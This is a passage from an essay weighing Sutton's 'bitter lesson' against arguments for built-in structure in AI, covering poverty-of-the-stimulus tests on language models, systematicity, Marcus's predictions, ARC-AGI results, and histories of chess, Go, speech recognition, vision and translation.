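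Patel ends up closer to Sutton than their argument suggested. Borrowing an analogy from Sutskever, he compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a necessary step between water wheels and fusion. He concedes that today's models can't learn continually, need enormous amounts of data and depend on a supply of human data that is hard to expand. If language models do reach AGI first, he thinks the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

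## The view that intelligence needs built-in structure

Newborn animals inherit a good deal of structure from evolution, and many researchers in linguistics, cognitive science and symbolic AI think machines need built-in structure too. They reject Sutton's advice to build in only the methods of discovery. Their proposals include building in a grammar, a way of combining symbols, or some notion of objects and other minds. Many of their arguments predate large language models by decades, so they can now be compared with what the models did.

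### Grammar and the child's small sample

Noam Chomsky named the "poverty of the stimulus" argument in 1980. According to the argument, children come to know rules of grammar for which the speech around them supplies too little evidence. Chomsky concluded that they are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints that excludes most conceivable languages. The usual examples include islands, parts of a sentence from which speakers can't move a question word. Nobody turns "Sam left because Ann invited Tom" into "Who did Sam leave because Ann invited?" Parents don't teach this, yet *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reviews experiments in which children were sensitive to some islands by about the age of three.

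In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) used this argument against language models. They wrote that a child builds a grammar from "minuscule data", while the programs consume terabytes and learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They also thought a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, but they reported no test of the sentence. To support the claim about impossible languages, they linked to a single experiment on recurrent networks.

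Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. They took a collection of transcribed speech, children's books and simple articles, and rewrote all of it according to rules that no human language uses. They trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on each altered language, five times with different random starting points, and measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 held-out sentences.

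| What the rule does to English | How GPT-2 did, compared with English or a near-English control |
|---|---|
| Puts each sentence in a new random order | Worst |
| Uses one fixed scrambled order for each sentence length | Next worst |
| Scrambles words within small windows | Better as the window shrinks |
| Reverses all or part of the sentence | Close |
| Moves the verb's singular or plural marker four words later | Almost level |

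In every group, the unaltered or nearly unaltered language was the easiest to learn. The differences in the last row were so small that Kallini and colleagues used a finer test. They measured how well the network predicted the marker itself, and it did best when the marker came straight after the verb.

Bowers and Mitchell, who ran the experiment that Chomsky linked to, think this misses his point (*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, 2025). A randomly shuffled language is hard because it has no word order to learn, and a language that scrambles words differently for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. Reversed sentences are a better test because they are orderly but impossible as a human language, and GPT-2 learned them almost as easily as English. In their view, learning even one such impossible language is enough to rule out the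 network as a model of how people learn.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine languages and six alterations. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They trained the networks somewhat differently from Kallini and colleagues, and acknowledge that such choices could change the result. A smaller test in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found natural language easier, with a final loss of 0.83 against 1.81 on reversed sentences, but with only one training run for each. The claim that language models learn everything with equal ease is therefore wrong, since they clearly struggle with some scrambles. It remains unsettled whether they share the human preference for some orderly languages over others, and all three tests used GPT-2, a design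 from 2019.

This matters less for the bitter lesson than linguists might expect. A machine that could learn both English and backwards English would be a poor theory of how children learn language, but it would still have learned English. A learner with few constraints should need more data, because it has to exclude rules that a child never considers.

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. At 7 million words a year, a child would need over 140,000 years to hear a trillion words.

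The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. In the first round in 2023, the best entry came within about 3% of human accuracy on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two similar ones. The winning model also beat Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words, on every group of tests except one for general language understanding. This is strong evidence that much of grammar can be learned from about as much language as a child encounters, without a built-in universal grammar.

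But the winning model went through its 100 million words over 450 times, and no child hears every sentence that often. The most popular idea borrowed from human learning was to present easy material first, as parents do. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried some version of it, mostly without success. The 2024 round found that entries with more compute did better, in line with the bitter lesson, so the organisers now limit how much text a model can process, repeats included. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds that learning from examples in the input, GPT-3's most striking ability, is still hard to produce at this scale.

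The evidence on islands is split in the same way. Large pretrained models follow many island constraints, so these can be learned from text. But the models still miss some known exceptions, such as "Which paper did you file without reading?", and models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the standard island types. The strongest form of Chomsky's argument, that such rules can't be learned from data at all, no longer holds, but nobody has yet shown that a general learner can learn all of them from what a child hears.

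### Systematic thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic attack on connectionism in 1988. Nearly twenty years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that the simplest networks couldn't compute certain functions. Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because it stores the relation separately from the names and can put either name in either slot. A network might learn one sentence and not the other, depending on its examples. They argued that networks without structured representations can't explain this systematic quality of thought, and that networks with them are only a way of building a symbolic machine out of neurons.

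Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this argument experimentally in 2018. Their artificial language, SCAN, has about 21,000 commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", each paired with a sequence of actions. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got over 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the full range of commands for the other verbs but only the single-word command "jump", and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". Anyone who knows "jump" and understands "walk twice" can do this, but the best network got only about 1% of these commands right. When the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best result was about 21%.

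Five years later, the same researchers reported in *Nature* that a network had passed the jump test. It was an ordinary transformer with no symbolic parts, but they had trained it on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented grammar. A word that meant a red circle in one puzzle meant something else in the next, so the network could do well only by combining the meanings supplied in the current puzzle. On one task with invented words, it got roughly 80% correct, about the same as people, and made similar mistakes. On SCAN's jump test it made errors less than 1% of the time, although it still failed when the answers were longer than those in training.

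Long commands turned out to be easier for a large language model. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a GPT-3 model 14 worked examples of splitting a command into shorter ones and translating those first. The model got over 99% of the long SCAN commands right, compared with 16% when the examples only showed step-by-step reasoning.

These results undermine the claim that a network can't behave systematically, but in both cases people supplied knowledge through the examples, which is Rogers's loophole again. Lake and Baroni designed puzzles that rewarded combination, and Zhou's team supplied the idea of splitting the problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma also remains, in the sense that a successful transformer may have built something like a symbolic machine inside itself. But that wouldn't support the view that designers have to build one in.

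Fodor and Pylyshyn also complained that connectionism treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes the remark and thinks language models have shown how powerful such modelling is. He sees a modest victory for associationism, the old theory that learning is the gradual adjustment of associations through experience. The victory is modest because the successes also depended on architectures the associationists never imagined, and on people finding ways to recast language, images and games as problems that one learning method could handle.

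Some defenders of symbolic methods accept Sutton's account of the past but think its lesson no longer applies. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, argues that formal grammars lost because linguists had to write every rule and dictionary entry by hand, and that language models can now write them. In his system, a language model first settles ambiguities, such as which sense of a word is meant. A grammar then turns the sentence into logic, and a separate program draws conclusions from it. The grammar handled all 33 test sentences once the ambiguities were settled, and the inference program got all 44 of its test cases right. A language model that had to produce the grammatical structure directly attached only 12.4% of words correctly.

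Thirty-three sentences are far too few to show that the approach escapes the bitter lesson. Language models helped Coppola write the grammar, but he still checked its rules and says that full automation hasn't been achieved. The old systems also worked well on the sentences their authors had in mind. The test would be whether coverage keeps growing with compute when nobody checks the rules.

### Objects and other minds

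Lake also wrote the best-known modern case for built-in structure, with Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) argues that children have "start-up software" very early. It includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects persist when hidden and don't pass through one another, and intuitive psychology, the assumption that other people have goals and beliefs. The researchers left open whether children are born with this software or learn it within months. Either way, they thought it explains why people need so little experience to learn something new.

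"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used Frostbite as its main example, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN, a reinforcement-learning network, played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional tester scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions of DQN caught up, but needed just as many hours. People can also switch to a new goal at once, such as losing as quickly as possible, while the network would need to be retrained.

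In 2021, a program called EfficientZero reached human level on the median Atari game after two hours of play on each. It started with no notion of objects, but learned a model of each game and used it to plan. Frostbite remained one of its weak games. The result shows that networks don't always need hundreds of hours of play, though people can still use what they know about ice and water in a game they have never seen, which EfficientZero can't do.

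Experiments on intuitive physics support both sides. In 2022, a DeepMind team trained a system called PLATO on 28 hours of video and tested it on physically possible and impossible clips, including some in which an object vanished behind a screen. PLATO represented each scene as a set of separate objects, and its predictions were less accurate on the impossible clips. Versions without separate objects did much worse, so the built-in structure helped. In 2025, a team at Meta reported that V-JEPA, the video model built on LeCun's idea of predicting summaries, picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one such test, although it had no built-in representation of objects. Models that predicted pixels did little better than chance. The choice of what to predict mattered a great deal, but it builds in much less knowledge than Lake and colleagues had seemed to think necessary.

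To test intuitive psychology, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models stories in which a character holds a false belief, and found that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. Ullman had meanwhile shown that such results could be brittle. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who has read only the label, believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate. This was a good reason to distrust early scores, but an error by one 2023 model can't show what text predictors are unable to learn.

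### Marcus's predictions

Marcus has been among the most persistent and specific public advocates of built-in structure. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it needs too much data and has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure. He wanted to keep deep learning and add symbols to it. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed hybrid systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. In March 2022, he warned in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever.

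He also gave examples. Some of the GPT-3 ones below come from an article he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

| Model | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. How many now? | Seventeen |
| GPT-2 | I left my clothes at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | At my mom's house |
| GPT-3 | You add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice, and you are thirsty. What next? | You drink it and die |
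| GPT-3 | The dining table won't fit through the door. What do you do? | Saw the door in half |
| GPT-3 | Your suit trousers are stained before court, but your swimsuit is clean. What do you wear? | The swimsuit |

These were among the worst answers. Davis and Marcus tried 157 questions on GPT-3, and by their own count it got about as many right as wrong.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander noted in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* that GPT-3 could answer most of the questions GPT-2 had got wrong, and predicted that a larger successor would do the same for GPT-3's failures. He was right, and GPT-4 and later models have answered questions of this kind easily. Marcus replied that success on published examples proved little, because they can end up in training data, and that a system without a real model of the world would fail on new ones. Alexander answered that people fail too, citing the psychologist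 Alexander Luria's interviews in the 1930s with uneducated Uzbek peasants who wouldn't reason about places they had never visited.

Marcus's reply is fair about the particular questions but much less convincing about the trend. If models were merely memorising his lists, they should have kept failing new questions of the same difficulty. Instead, critics had to look for harder ones. Alexander won a related bet with a reader that image generators would learn to draw scenes with several objects in the right relations, after an OpenAI model did so in 2025. Marcus had mocked an earlier generator for drawing an astronaut riding a horse when asked for a horse riding an astronaut.

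His forecasts for GPT-4, from December 2022, were more accurate. He correctly predicted that it would still invent facts, reason unreliably and fall short of AGI. He also predicted that its output wouldn't be dependable enough to control other software, which has held up poorly now that coding agents do this routinely. The forecasts that held up were about reliability, while most of the failed ones were about abilities he thought a bigger network would lack.

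By 2026, Marcus had moved to a simpler claim, that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". He thinks spending trillions of dollars on data centres is a bad bargain, and he correctly counts Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun as people who no longer believe in pure scaling. But none of the three wants the built-in structure that Marcus has wanted since 2018. Sutskever is looking for a better learning principle and LeCun for a different prediction target, and both expect the structure to be learned. Marcus also cites Elon Musk's admission that his AI company, xAI, was "not built right", but this is weak evidence about scaling.

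Marcus's better evidence comes from systems that combine a network with symbolic software. AI labs now let models write and run Python, and in 2025 Marcus argued that this practice had quietly vindicated him. AlphaProof checks its proofs with a formal verifier, which is also symbolic. Sutton's supporters can answer that a programming language is a tool with no knowledge of any particular domain, and that the model learns when to use it.

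### Chollet's test of learning efficiency

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objects to the way the field measures progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical weights, his formula is roughly

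intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

A program that needs ten million games to learn chess is less intelligent by this measure than one that gets equally good after a hundred, if both started with the same knowledge.

To test it, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language does not help with the puzzles, which assume only the knowledge Chollet thinks all people start from, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals.

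For years, the ARC benchmark provided the best evidence that scale was not enough. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in training compute. The 2024 competition raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, but the grand prize went unclaimed. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, far outside the competition's limits. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public puzzle set.

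The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published ARC-AGI-2, with harder grid puzzles, and then ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small interactive games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and have to work out the goal, the rules and a plan by acting. People can solve every game. The score also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so an inefficient win earns less, and a score of 60% doesn't mean the system solved 60% of the games.

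The July 2026 results below are from the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, and the September ones from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | About 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 77% |
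| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes each game state to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the score to compare with the rows above it. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material the model has in view at any moment. Both scores are from the same day. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Marcus disputed that too, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*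 (September 2026).

Supporters of scaling can point out that Chollet designed these tests to be hard for large networks, and each stayed hard for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, even on the stricter harness. These gains came from general models that also write code and answer questions.

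Chollet's side sees the same history as a series of new ideas. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved while laboratories scaled pretraining, and jumped when models began to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second test, concludes that progress "requires moving beyond simply scaling the formerly prevailing deep learning paradigm". The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is another example, since it came from better software around the model rather than a larger model.

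That is a good argument against relying on pretraining alone, but it gives little support to built-in structure. Neither long reasoning nor context management contains any knowledge of objects or goals, and both use more compute as it becomes available. The history fits the weak scaling hypothesis better than the view that designers must supply the concepts children start with.

Counting actions leaves out the experience a model gained in training, which Chollet's formula includes. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped that these counts would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn, but the count begins only when the game does. If a laboratory had let its model practise on a million invented games, the model might match a person move for move on a new one. It would still be much less intelligent than the person by Chollet's definition, because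 his formula divides by experience.

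## Whether computation beat knowledge in chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton bases the bitter lesson on the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, covering each in a paragraph or less. He adds that the change in speech research spread to the rest of language processing. Machine translation is a good test of that claim. The engineers who built the winning systems wrote much longer accounts, and several credit human knowledge that Sutton leaves out.

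### Deep Blue

A standard chess program searches through possible sequences of moves by both sides, up to some depth limit. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence, and the program works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side always picks its best option. Sutton says that "massive, deep search" of this kind beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess.

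The contest between those two approaches was over well before 1997. Feng-hsiung Hsu recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that early programs tried to emulate human thinking, and that the program Chess 4.5 first showed in the late 1970s that hardware speed might be more fruitful. Fast machines led the field from then on. The 1997 match was between IBM's Deep Blue and a person, so it couldn't show which kind of program was better.

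*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine's predecessors. The fourth column below counts the groups of related chess features that each machine's evaluation function could recognise.

| Machine | First played | Positions per second | Feature groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 | 1 | Among the top programs |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 0.7–2 million | 4 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
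| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4–7 million | 4 | Beat Denmark's national team 3–1 |
| Deep Blue (first version) | 1996 | 50–100 million | 32 | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue (second version) | 1997 | 100–200 million | 38 | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

Speed and chess knowledge grew together, so it is hard to credit either one alone. Between its two matches against Kasparov, Deep Blue became about twice as fast, but the team thought the search was already good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. The function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, and many of the new ones fixed weaknesses that Kasparov or the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed.

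One of these features gave a rook a bonus for standing on a file with no pawn in the way, because rooks are stronger there. The rook got about half that bonus if a pawn from its own side stood in the way but might soon capture something and clear the file. Campbell and colleagues say that this rule was critical in the second game. They set most of the feature weights by hand. Grandmasters also wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games nudged the machine towards moves that experts had favoured.

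Hsu said his first priority was to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on each chip, with speed second. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, instead emphasizes speed, which it says the builders had always gone to great lengths to exploit. Both accounts are partly right, because the chips were fast enough to let Hsu put knowledge first.

Much of Deep Blue's power also came from a search method called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, which lets it look roughly twice as far ahead. Hsu estimates that at Deep Blue's scale, pruning was equivalent to a speedup of up to 40 billion times. People invented alpha-beta pruning, but it works in any game of this type, so it counts as a general method in Sutton's sense.

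Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote an early reply to Sutton, calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. That is the fairer description. By 1997, heavy search had beaten attempts to imitate human thinking, but Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge.

### Go

Go programmers couldn't use this approach. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody wrote a good evaluation function for it. *Learning to Play (2026)*, a book on games and reinforcement learning, says that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go. Programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied instead on libraries of patterns and rules about which groups of stones were safe. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, gave one of the best of these programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

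In 2006 Rémi Coulom and others found a way to search without an evaluation function, now called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it and counts how often each side wins. It must also decide which moves deserve more of these trial games. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of trials the move has had, w is the number it won, N is the total number of trials from that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried.

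Progress was quick after that. In 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and by 2013 Coulom's program had done so with only four stones. This largely fits Sutton's account, although MoGo also used patterns written by people to make the moves in its trial games more sensible.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added learning by using two neural networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. One learned to predict expert moves from about 30 million positions in games that people had played online, then improved by playing against itself. The other learned to estimate who was winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the time, by four games to one. Its inputs included features based on human knowledge of Go, such as whether a stone could escape a ladder, a staircase-shaped chase across the board.

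AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, dropped the human games and most of those features. It started with random play. Its single network takes a position and returns move probabilities p and a value v, its estimate of the result. A tree search that uses this network produces better move probabilities, π, and the game eventually produces a result z, either +1 or −1. Training then reduces

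(z − v)² − π · ln p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first term teaches the network to foresee results, and the second teaches it to suggest at once the moves that it could previously find only by searching.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. It used four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. This is the most famous result in Sutton's favour, but AlphaGo Zero differed in more than learning without human games. DeepMind had also redesigned the network, and its tests found that the new design accounted for a large part of the improvement.

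Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of human knowledge. DeepMind trained a copy of the new network on human games alone. This copy was stronger than the self-taught version at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within a day. DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which used the new network and training method but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

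Go strongly supports the lesson because human knowledge first helped the program and then held it back, as Sutton says it does. But AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge. It was programmed with the rules, used a convolutional network suited to a grid, and got eight training examples from each position by treating rotations and reflections as equivalent.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used AlphaGo Zero's method with less knowledge of Go. AlphaZero didn't use the Go board's rotational and reflective symmetries, because chess doesn't have them. It still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, though AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games, more than four times as many.

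In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship and was an open-source program of the same general type as Deep Blue. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, an unusual rule that critics thought unfair to Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller test in *AlphaZero*, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

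Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess strength, make it possible to compare these margins. If a player scores a share s of the available points, counting a draw as half, the difference in rating is

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

AlphaZero's results imply a lead over Stockfish of 100 Elo points in the first match and 52 in the second, larger one. It still won the second match clearly, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

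Demis Hassabis told VentureBeat that AlphaZero was a thousand times more efficient than handcrafted programs in its "brute force calculation". It examined only about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, but it did far more arithmetic on each one. At the rated speed of its four chips, AlphaZero could perform about six billion operations per position, whereas Hsu puts Deep Blue's figure at up to 40,000. AlphaZero shifted computation from wide search to better judgement of each position, which fits the bitter lesson.

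Nielsen guessed, though he admitted he had no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything like AlphaZero in 1997. A rough calculation supports his guess. AlphaZero generated its chess games on 5,000 chips in about nine hours. Google rated each chip at 92 trillion simple operations a second, which makes at most 1.5 × 10²² operations. Hsu estimates that Deep Blue did the equivalent of eight trillion a second, so a machine like it would have needed up to 59 years to generate the games. The two kinds of operation aren't quite the same and chips rarely reach their rated speed, but even a tenth of that time would have been far too long. Researchers had already tried learned evaluations in the 1990s. Silver and colleagues mention one from 1995, NeuroChess, which won only 13% of its games against an ordinary program.

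In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could replace the evaluation function experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of about 93 Elo points over 60,000 test games. The program improved even though, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the network halved the number of positions it could search per second. In version 16.1, released in 2024, the Stockfish team removed the handwritten evaluation entirely.

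A community of experts throwing out decades of its own work is an excellent example of Sutton's lesson. But Stockfish still differed from AlphaZero because it kept alpha-beta search, with many refinements that chess programmers had devised and tested over millions of games. In that form it retook the lead. According to the team's notes for version 16, Stockfish was reliably winning the main tournaments, usually against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

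According to the notes for Stockfish 18, its network was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The notes also describe a new kind of input, designed by people, that directly shows the network which pieces are under threat. The strongest chess program therefore combines computation with human chess knowledge again, although people contribute much less of that knowledge than they did to Deep Blue.

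### Speech recognition

Sutton's third case is a speech recognition competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored in the 1970s. In his account, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, while others used statistical methods that "did much more computation" and were based on hidden Markov models. He writes that the statistical methods won.

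A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the parts of a vowel or consonant. Each state has some probability of leading to each possible next state and of producing each possible sound. A computer can estimate these probabilities from recordings.

DARPA's programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and aimed to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and under 10% error. BBN, a research company, built the most elaborate entry. *Speech Understanding Research, 1974-76*, a former team member's page, describes how the system used syntax, meaning and the speaker's purpose alongside phonetics to compensate for unclear sounds. The speech scientist Dennis Klatt reviewed the final tests in 1977.

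| System | Sentences understood | Average number of possible next words | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 95% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 91% | 33 | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 44% | 196 | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 24% | 105 | 92 |

Harpy won, and it used the least computation of the four. It also had one of the easiest tasks, because at each point it had to choose among far fewer words than BBN's system did. Harpy's lead in the table is therefore larger than the advantage of its method.

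Harpy doesn't fit Sutton's account of a victory for hidden Markov models. Its designers wrote a grammar, the pronunciations of every word and rules for how words run together, then compiled everything into one network of about 15,000 states. The program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, dropping any path that scored too far below the best one. Harpy borrowed its single network from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that was a hidden Markov model, but left out Dragon's transition probabilities. Its knowledge came mostly from people, and its advantage over the other three systems was a simpler and more thorough search.

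The statistical victory that Sutton describes came later, largely from a group at IBM that Frederick Jelinek led and that took no part in the DARPA contest. Jelinek's group treated recognition as guessing which words W had most probably produced the sound A, which means choosing the W that maximises

P(W) × P(A | W).

The first factor came from a language model that counted how often each word followed the two before it in a large collection of text, and the second came from a hidden Markov model. Neither part needed a linguist to write a grammar, and Jelinek is supposed to have said that his recogniser improved whenever a linguist left. His colleague Robert Mercer told a 1985 meeting that "There is no data like more data", according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

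In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, also from Carnegie Mellon, used hidden Markov models to get 96% of words right on a task with a 997-word vocabulary, for speakers who weren't in its training data. This was harder than recognising familiar speakers, as Harpy did after training on some sample sentences from each one. Sphinx still depended on a pronunciation dictionary, and like other recognisers it converted sound into a form based on human hearing.

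Neural networks took over more of the system after 2010. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used one to replace the part of a hidden Markov model that scores sounds, and kept the rest, including the dictionary. Errors on recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4% of words to 18.5%. Later systems learned to convert sound directly to text, and OpenAI's Whisper (2022) was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Even Whisper takes its audio input on the mel scale, which spaces pitches according to how people hear them.

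Sutton is right about the trend in speech recognition over fifty years. At each stage, systems learned more of what designers had written by hand. But he merges the DARPA contest with the rise of statistical methods, and the contest's winner was a knowledge-based system that used less computation than its rivals.

### Computer vision

For about a decade, SIFT was one of the best-known tools for recognising things in pictures. David Lowe designed it to find points in an image that stay recognisable when the image shrinks or rotates. SIFT divides the area around each point into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. A separate program then learned which combinations of these numbers indicated a dog or a bicycle, so these systems did learn, but from features a person had designed.

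ImageNet's yearly contest tested this approach on 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled training pictures. An answer counted as an error if the right label wasn't among the system's five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%. The best system with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before.

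Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, so new computation explains much of this result. Krizhevsky's team trained on two graphics processors for five or six days. They wrote that faster processors and larger datasets alone should improve their results, and over the next few years this prediction came true.

AlexNet still contained human knowledge, including convolution, as Sutton accepts. The team trained it on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each picture, which taught it that such changes don't alter what a picture shows. People had also labelled all 1.2 million images. In a rough note from around 2020, Nielsen observes that the best image networks kept using ideas specific to images, and he regards attempts to do without them as closer to stunts than to the state of the art. That was fair at the time but soon became outdated.

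### Machine translation

Early translation programs combined dictionaries with hand-written grammar rules. In 1966 a critical government report ended most American funding for them, but companies kept building them. The best known, Systran, served the US Air Force and the European Commission for decades.

Around 1990, researchers from IBM's speech group, Mercer among them, applied their method to translation. They treated a French sentence f as if it were a distorted recording of an English sentence e, and looked for the e that maximised P(e) × P(f | e). They estimated P(f | e) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. In a DARPA test in 1993, the IBM system's output read more fluently than that of Systran, a rule-based system, but preserved less of the meaning. Google used Systran for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical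 system.

The statistical systems of that period translated whole phrases learned from data. In 2003 Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu tested allowing only phrases that a linguist would recognise as units, such as "the old house" but not "house on the", and the translations got worse. This is the clearest example in translation of Sutton's stronger claim, that built-in knowledge hinders a system.

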